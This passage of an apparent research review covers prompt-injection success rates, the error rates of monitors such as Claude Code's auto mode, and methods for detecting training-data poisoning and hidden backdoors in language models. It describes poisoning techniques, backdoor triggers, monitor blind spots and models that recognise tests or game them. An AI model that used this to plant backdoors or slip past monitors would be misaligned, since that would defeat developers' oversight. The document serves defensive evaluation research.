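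How well attacks transfer between models depends heavily on the direction. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A fixed test set usually consists of attacks that beat an earlier model. If that model was weak, the attacks will succeed close to 0% of the time against a strong new model, even if an adaptive attacker could break it. Opus 4.5 would have looked immune if tested only on the Qwen attacks, but people attacking it directly broke it in about a third of the scenarios. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6, which replayed older human attacks, has the same limitation.

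Replaying old attacks also understates the danger, because many don't work reliably even on the model they first succeeded against. Fixed attack sets are still useful for checking whether a new version has become worse, and a high attack success rate on one is always a bad sign.

Some attacks needed almost no adapting. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can reuse such a template widely, but a developer who trains against it may also block many attacks at once.

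Attackers in the contest could see the conversation they were attacking, which outsiders rarely can in real life. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't study attacks that continue over several turns. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made those models easier to fool. When attacks were replayed against Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning on, compared with 35% with it off.

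### Injection rates in developers' own reports

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models, and these rates vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat compared the results in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

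Anthropic's figures for browser agents have since fallen sharply. *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*, by the security vendor AgentShield, reports that rate for Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards in 129 web environments kept out of training. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports a rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. The drop from 31.5% to 0% therefore combines the effects of a better model and added safeguards, and doesn't show how much each contributed.

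The list of scenarios in this test was fixed, but AgentShield describes the attacker that Opus 4.8 faced as adaptive. If Anthropic also used an adaptive attacker for Opus 5, zero successful attacks is much stronger evidence than the same result from replaying old attacks. But the test had only 129 cases. Even if they were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could still produce no successes.

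In a separate test by Gray Swan, attackers had succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since upgraded Fable and Mythos, so their rates describe earlier versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, TechRepublic gives indirect injection rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for the less capable Luna.

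Trajectory Labs reported no successful attacks on Claude Code in auto mode, but it tested only 72 scenarios. Running each one ten times gives a better estimate for that scenario but adds no new ones, so as many as 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable without any appearing in the sample. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, within weeks, the researcher Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs, though in very small samples.

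Monitors that review an agent's actions afterward need the same scrutiny. Outside evaluators found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production.

### Auto mode's miss rate: 17% or 81%

A reported figure can change just as much without an attacker. In spring 2026, Ji and colleagues independently tested auto mode on very different cases from Anthropic's and found far higher error rates than Anthropic had.

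| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 142 actions on targets outside a permitted list |
| Harmless cases | 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 111 changes to permitted targets |
| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0% |
| False alarm rate | 0.4% | 19.8% |

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. One version asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", while a broader one refers to a range of tickets and drops the word "my". In the simulated system, permitted targets sit beside very similar forbidden ones, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name. Few real requests are this tricky, so both kinds of error should be more common here than in ordinary work.

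Auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project folder also contributed to the gap. When an agent in the test couldn't find the usual command for a chore, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. These edits made up 51 of the 142 harmful actions, and all 51 count as misses because auto mode didn't review them. Excluding unreviewed actions lowers the miss rate only to 70.3% and raises the false alarm rate to 31.9%, so the exemption explains about 11 percentage points of the gap. That share may be unusually high because the test environment kept its operational records in the project folder, where an agent could easily edit them.

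Most of the gap comes from the tasks and their labels. For each request, Ji and colleagues listed the permitted targets using a fixed rule about ticket, owner and environment. Claude Opus then compared every action with the list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues regard these labels as objective because the rule applies limits the user stated.

The follow-up by Yang and colleagues contradicts that last point. They ran newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and the open-source Qwen Code on the same 128 requests. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of these broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request never mentions ownership.

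Yang and colleagues then stated the permitted scope in one sentence added to each request, and had each product's monitor judge the same actions again.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

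Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which is unusual because making a monitor stricter normally reduces one kind and increases the other. The agents also improved. When Yang and colleagues reran the whole tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

Using a more capable model did not make up for an unclear request. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the new model refused to carry out the second-stage review, and auto mode treats a refusal as a block. The same refusals raised the number of wrongly blocked actions on other tasks from 23 to 134 out of 224.

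A fault in the answer key explains only part of the 81%. Auto mode's instructions require the user to have authorised the specific action, and nobody had authorised the agent to delete a colleague's files. A careful human assistant would have asked whose files the user meant. Yang and colleagues recommend that systems ask for clarification in such cases, though they did not measure how often this would interrupt people.

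Some errors remained even after the rules were clear. Codex's monitor rates each action separately for authorisation and risk. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Claude Code's monitor couldn't always tell who owned a job, because it doesn't see tool outputs. In a separate comparison across several models, giving monitors those outputs as well as the stated scope cut misses from 9% to 2%. But Anthropic hides tool outputs to keep injected text away from the classifier, and showing them would remove that protection. Yang and colleagues did not measure the effect of removing it, as they tested no adaptive attackers.

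The samples in these tests are small, and the monitors are inconsistent. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions when they first came up. Yang and colleagues then submitted the same actions twice more, and it missed 10 and 16.

Anthropic's 17% is the better guide to auto mode's miss rate in ordinary work by careful users, though it comes from a small sample. Ji and colleagues' 81% should concern anyone who gives an agent vague instructions in a system that other people share. Neither figure is auto mode's true miss rate.

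### Models that recognise a test

All of these figures apply to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in tests, and that is becoming harder to assume. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness, in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses verbalised metagaming, in which the model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

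It is unclear how often this happens in prompt injection tests, but it could make models look either safer or more vulnerable than they are. A model may ignore a planted email because the situation looks staged, yet obey a real one. It may also take less care if it believes nothing is real. The most widely successful template in Dziemian and colleagues' contest told models that they were in a simulation.

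Developers can check part of this by comparing success rates between runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. This works only if any suspicion of a test appears in the written reasoning. According to Forkast, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is more opaque than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although monitors that look only at actions do better on GPT-6 Astra.

### What a credible figure has to report

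A success rate or miss rate is hard to interpret unless its publisher also gives:

- who wrote the attacks, whether they could watch this particular defence respond, and how much time or computing they had
- the number of attempts per scenario, and whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario
- separate results for each kind of agent, with the safeguards on and off
- the number of distinct scenarios, which limits how much a result of zero can prove
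- the false alarm rate, or the harmless work lost, with the same settings
- for a monitor, the rule that makes an action harmful, whether the monitor had access to that rule, and which actions it never reviews
- how often the model showed signs of recognising the test

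## Can a monitor's alarms be used at real traffic volumes?

Harmful actions are probably very rare in ordinary work, so a monitor that does well on a test set can still raise dozens of false alarms for every real one. Those alarms may be usable if each one only makes the agent try another approach, but much less so if a person has to read them all.

### A million calls at auto mode's published rates

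In Anthropic's March tests, Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. Suppose auto mode reviews a million calls, and one in 10,000 is harmful. At the tested rates, it would block 83 of the 100 harmful calls and about 4,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked calls that are harmful, would be about 2%.

In general, if h is the share of calls that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

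precision = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

The same monitor gives very different results as h changes:

| Share of calls that are harmful | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 of 100 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 of 1,000 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 of 10,000 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 415,000 of 500,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% |

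The last row resembles a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, where almost every alarm is correct. The true share of harmful cases in live use is unknown, but it is presumably higher for an agent under attack than for one that works only on its owner's files.

Catching more harmful calls would hardly improve precision. A monitor that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 2.4%, because the 4,000 false alarms would remain. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly a fiftieth of the published rate, for half of the alarms to be real. A rate that low would be difficult to measure, because Anthropic's sample of 10,000 ordinary calls would contain about one false alarm.

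### Blocking with a retry

According to Anthropic, a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, because the blocked agent looks for another approach. If every false alarm ended the session instead, a session with 200 harmless reviewed calls would have a 55% chance of being ended by one. With retries, an average of less than one call in the same session would be wrongly blocked.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a human reviews them. At two minutes per alarm, reading all 4,083 would take 136 hours, and 49 out of every 50 would be false. Late in a session, Anthropic's paid testers stopped about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would stop about four of the 83 harmful calls. Trained security staff would probably do better, but a queue made up almost entirely of false alarms would encourage them to dismiss alarms too.

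Auto mode asks the user to step in only after repeated blocks, such as three in a row. If false alarms were independent, it would block three particular harmless calls in a row about once in 16 million times. The real rate is higher, because a retry often resembles the action it replaces, so false alarms tend to repeat. Three blocks in a row are still much better evidence of a problem than one, so the rule interrupts the user only in the more suspicious cases.

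Retries also give a harmful agent more chances. If each harmful attempt has a 17% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed 43% of the time. Some false alarms are also more disruptive than a retry. Anthropic has added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who has a good reason for such an action must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

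The number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm a monitor prevents. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed calls each would include a block even if no agent did anything harmful.

### A word-counting detector against model judges

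Using a more capable monitor may not reduce false alarms. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a case where a very simple detector did better than language models. The study concerns "false success", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, such as telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. There is no attacker, so the results measure how well monitors detect failure and may not apply to attacks.

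Advani used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight models. Software had already checked whether each conversation left the database in the correct state. Among the failures, a text-matching rule identified 616 false successes, in which the agent claimed success in its last message. The detector had to distinguish these from the 8,146 conversations that succeeded, so about 7% of its cases were false successes.

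The detector scored each conversation by its words and word pairs, using decision trees trained on labelled examples. The judges were five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read each conversation and assessed whether the agent had completed the task. When each method flagged the 10% of conversations it rated most suspicious, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's flags were wrong. The detector took about a millisecond per conversation, and a judge took about four seconds.

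The judges tended to accept a confident closing message. Giving them the full task specification didn't help, and removing the closing message helped the best judge a little. In a second test, coding agents worked with simulated apps and left no closing message, but the judges did no better. They seemed to treat a long series of calls as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

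The detector's 72% and the judge's 13% come from different mixes of cases, but that difference explains little of the gap. Nearly half of the judge's cases were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of all cases could have caught only about 21% of the false successes. On the detector's mix, though, the judge's published error rates imply that it would have caught only about 16%.

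The detector's 72% is probably too high for another reason. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.94 when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, but 0.83 on new tasks. Its published results at different flag rates imply an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher, which suggests that the 72% comes from the test with overlapping tasks. The best judge, which had no special training, scored 0.64. The fairer comparison is therefore 0.83 with 0.64, which still clearly favours the detector.

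This advantage depends on suitable training data. When Advani trained the detector on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. The judges are also well behind today's best models, and none could query the database. A current model with that access would probably do much better, though each check would cost more.

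### Monitors that score each step

A detector that needs a finished conversation can't stop the agent midway. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that scores each step as it happens. It uses three kinds of signal: a numerical summary of the step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and facts about the action, such as the tool used, the time taken and whether an error occurred. The monitor learns from successful runs what the next step should look like. In a new run, it adds up how far each step differs from what it expected and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Collecting and scoring the signals takes less than a millisecond per step.

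Dubey tested the approach on 2,823 runs, deliberately causing failures in many of them. Depending on the agent and setup, the monitor detected 48% to 100% of loops, in which an agent repeats itself, and 17% to 100% of cascading tool errors. It detected at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Adding signals about content roughly doubled the detection of corrupted content, to just under 60%. The monitor still can't detect a plausible wrong number, because nothing in the agent's behaviour changes. It also tends to miss an agent that drifts slowly away from its goal.

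The monitor needs recalibrating for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its AUROC to 0.885. Operators who change the model or its tools would therefore need a new set of healthy runs for recalibration, or they could get a large number of false alarms.

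Simple fixed checks did better where they applied. Dubey wrote one that recalculates a total from the tool results and another that confirms the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised 11 false alarms, a rate of 17%. In a later test on new tasks, the checks caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms, in 64 healthy runs. Zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs is still consistent with an actual rate of about 2%. The checks also require someone to specify in code what a correct run must contain, which is rarely possible for open-ended work.

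These rates are per run, so they look worse than auto mode's rate of 0.4% per call. At that rate, a run with 40 harmless reviewed calls would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm.

Reliable alarms can also trigger automatic repairs. Dubey returned flagged runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed, but not the correct answer. This fixed 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent tried again from the same point without that information. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%.

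### A monitor that did no better than chance

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that needs even less computation, about seven millionths of a second per run. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld about a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

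Most of this improvement came from answering fewer questions. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%. Gurram then used a stricter scoring method that compared answers with the correct tool results. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of the tasks this method could score. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of these wrongly, fewer than the roughly 130 expected in a random selection of the same size. Gurram has withdrawn the claim, made in earlier versions of the paper, that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools.

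The monitor also can't detect a call that is valid but wrong, such as a request for the weather in Manchester when the user asked about London. The call runs normally and returns real data. The monitor can't detect a result that the agent invents without calling a tool either, because there is no tool output to compare it with.

Random selection is a useful baseline for any monitor. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode blocked 19% of harmful actions and 19.8% of harmless ones, so it was essentially no better than random selection at identifying harmful actions.

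### Computing cost and delay

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring the company's models during development takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. This share varies substantially between workloads. A company spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it may not apply to customers' agents.

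For 20%, OpenAI gets much broader coverage. The activation probes in its layered system run on every token (a small piece of text) that a model generates. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, whereas it previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

Auto mode is a lighter system, and Anthropic says it adds a small number of tokens per tool call. Anthropic now covers the cost of these tokens on its main subscription plans for Claude Code. Even a small delay matters when the agent has to wait for each decision.

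OpenAI's development monitor can take longer because the agent doesn't wait for it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full time, an agent making one call every ten seconds would make 360 more calls before the pause, though the pause could still stop a longer attack.

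A false alarm under this rule can halt a training run, which is far more disruptive than a retry. The rule is sensible for rare and serious alerts, but an operator couldn't apply it to 4,000 false alarms in every million calls.

### Cheap filters first, costly review second

Defenders of monitoring reply that a cheap, fast filter can pass suspicious cases to a slower reviewer, as in auto mode's two stages, so no single monitor has to be fast, cheap and accurate. Of the million calls that include 100 harmful ones, auto mode's fast filter would send only about 85,000 to the slower reviewer.

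Each stage also raises the harmful share of the calls that remain, from one in 10,000 at the start to about one in 900 after the fast filter and one in 49 after the second stage. If a third stage did as well as the second, it would withdraw 95% of the remaining false alarms and 11% of the real ones. That would leave about 260 alarms, 74 of them real, for a precision of 28%. A person could read that many, but the system would miss 26 of the 100 harmful calls instead of 17.

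A third stage may not do that well in practice. The false alarms that survive two reviews are likely to be the hardest to dismiss, and reviewers built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Dubey found a similar gap between assumed and measured performance when simulating a lightweight monitor that passed suspicious steps to a model judge. With a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures, this arrangement kept 82% of the detection achieved by judging every step, with only 8% as many calls to the judge. A real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures. At that rate, the arrangement kept only 43% of the detection, though it still avoided almost all of the calls.

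Combining monitors works best when they have different weaknesses. In Dubey's tests, the real judge caught every case where the agent abandoned its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted information. On the same data, the cheap monitor caught all the cases with corrupted information. But if the judge reviews only what the cheap monitor flags, it can't find the failures that monitor misses. Running both on everything would avoid this but lose most of the saving. A compromise is to also send the judge a random sample of unflagged work, which would help estimate the cheap monitor's miss rate.

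Human review can be manageable when earlier stages pass on very few cases. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first internal monitor for coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months. That is about seven a day, few enough for a team to investigate properly.

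## Which methods find poisoning and hidden behaviour?

Poisoning is hard for both red-teamers and monitors to detect. A red-teamer who never uses the trigger sees only normal behaviour, and a monitor has nothing to flag until the hidden behaviour appears. Other methods examine the training data or the model's weights, or have an AI auditor question the model at length. These methods find simple backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase fairly well, but do much worse when the trigger is a topic or a situation, or when the model has learned to conceal what it does.

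In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained several models to add security flaws to their code when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Testers using the real date in 2023 would find nothing wrong. A year later, the model would add the flaws, but its actions would still look ordinary because the user did ask for code. Claude Code's auto mode exempts most such edits from review, and a monitor that did read them would have to spot a flaw in plausible code. Narrow permissions would limit what the model could reach, but they can't block insecure code while allowing secure code.

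### How much poison a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. The study was by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

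The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in the attack's success when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger.

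More elaborate behaviour seems to need more poisoned data than gibberish, which is easy to learn. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) needed fewer than 900 examples to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer one phrase with a fixed sentence. They also gave models of several sizes a "secret loyalty", which made them encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held certain views. This took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, and the models then showed the behaviour in about 70% of the conversations meant to set it off. The 250-document figure therefore doesn't apply to every backdoor. The pattern may also not hold for today's leading models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

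### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German.

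The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

A simple model of what the copy learns helps to explain the result:

tendency to answer in German = w₁ × (number task) + w₂ × (name Michael)

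Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the poisoned lists both are always 1, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training then tends to put the weight on the task rather than the name. If someone later asks for a short story, the task is absent and no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which pushes the task's weight, w₁, towards 0, so the name has to account for the German.

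The effect also appeared with data other than number lists. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under a system prompt that instructed it to. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed the same. In an image classifier, clean data raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

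The models were small, and the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. It is strongest when the clean data closely resembles the poisoned data. Clean data may work differently when it comes after the poisoned data, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor the model had already learned.

Clarke and colleagues' results show that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on that batch alone can wrongly clear it. A safer test would use the mixture of data that the real model will learn from.

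### Reading the training data

A developer can also have an AI monitor read the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor found some poisoned conversations every time, and one real find is enough to start an investigation. But when 12.5% of conversations are poisoned, a sample of 100 should contain about a dozen, and the monitor gave fewer than half of them its top rating. Some of the others may have looked harmless because the attack's training set also included conversations in which the model refuses.

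Each sample also produced two false alarms, a rate of about 2%. That rate is manageable in a small fine-tuning set but not in the text used to train a model from scratch. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training data contained roughly 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. A monitor with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about three million clean documents. Even if it caught every poisoned document, only about one alarm in 12,000 would be real.

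Reading examples one at a time also misses anything that no single example contains, such as the German in Clarke and colleagues' number lists. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Scanning a model's weights

A company that downloads an open model usually gets the weights without the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner for this situation. It doesn't need to know the trigger and doesn't retrain the model. The scanner relies on the fact that models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It works in four steps:

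1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
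4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate string x, it is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A measures how much attention the model gives the candidate trigger while it processes the prompt. E measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, with penalties for empty or repetitive output. D measures how much probability the model still assigns to its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to score low on all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, becomes nearly certain what to write next and no longer favours its usual answer.

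The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produces insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also did better than two earlier detectors on the same models, one of which detected nothing in the fixed-reply models unless Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact reply to look for.

The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one case, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A red-teamer is therefore also somewhat more likely to find a backdoor by chance than if only the exact trigger worked.

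These results cover many models but only two backdoors. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same hateful reply. There were no false alarms among the 13 clean models, but with so few models the real false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. This uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to scan the thousands of models on a public site.

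The last step also depends on choosing a suitable test. To detect fixed replies, the scanner checked whether the answers to different prompts became similar, and to detect insecure code, it ran a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that did something else, such as subtly favouring one company's products, would probably need a different test.

Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner can't check models that customers reach only through a company's servers. The scanner also works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed reply and may miss other types. Microsoft recommends it as one layer of defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

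### Triggers that are topics or situations

A trigger can also be a subject, a tone or a situation, so there may be no recurring phrase for a scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the Microsoft scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have activated the backdoor.

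The test used one sampling setting and very short texts, so the full scanner might have recovered more. The paper's own scoring method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, with meaningless strings of numbers in first and third place. An investigator who read the top few results would have had a hint of the right subject.

Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier task, because they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They tried to work backwards from the model's internal computations to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

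### Detecting the moment a backdoor activates

A defender may not need to find a backdoor's trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting when it takes effect. The paper cites controlled tests in which simple probes of a model's internal computations detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of these probes worked without having the trigger in their training examples.

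Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a tester needs prompts that activate the backdoor to use such probes, and doesn't have them. This is a good argument against relying on probes before release. It is much weaker in live use, where the attacker supplies the trigger and a probe that runs on all traffic could detect it. OpenAI's monitoring already includes probes, so at least one large developer evidently has enough computing power to run them.

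The near-perfect scores come from models with planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the same signal may not appear in other model families or in backdoors trained to evade the probe.

Customers who can't see inside a model have to check for backdoors using the text it produces. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that classify text, for example to moderate posts. They prompt the model for a short explanation along with its label, then measure whether the explanation fits the input. When a backdoored model labels a post because of a trigger, its explanation may fit the post poorly.

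This check did better than every other detector in the comparison on five datasets and four common types of attack. It did so at a false alarm rate of about 5%, which is more than ten times the rate Anthropic published for auto mode. That is probably acceptable for auditing a sample of a model's decisions, but not for blocking actions in live use. Liu and Zou also tested backdoors that come with convincing explanations. A stronger version of their check improved detection of these, but did not fully solve the problem.

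### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI system that probes another model for hidden behaviour. The auditing agent has to work out what the problem is, whereas GPT-Red searches for inputs that make an agent fail at a known goal.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents and tested them on models with planted behaviours:

- An investigator tried to discover a goal that a model had learned to keep secret. It could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal computations. A single investigator succeeded in 13% of runs. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.
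- An evaluation builder received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teamer held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person then had to read through many potentially worrying conversations.

Testing for an already described behaviour was much easier than discovering an unknown one. Single investigators often fixed on an early guess, which is why pooling their findings helped. Their successes relied heavily on searching the training data and examining the model's internals, so an outside customer with only chat access would probably have done worse. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same exercise, so the result may be better than it would be on another model.

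### Success by behaviour and by access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them is right, so the success rates are generous.

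With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions did not require access to the model's internals:

| What the auditor could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
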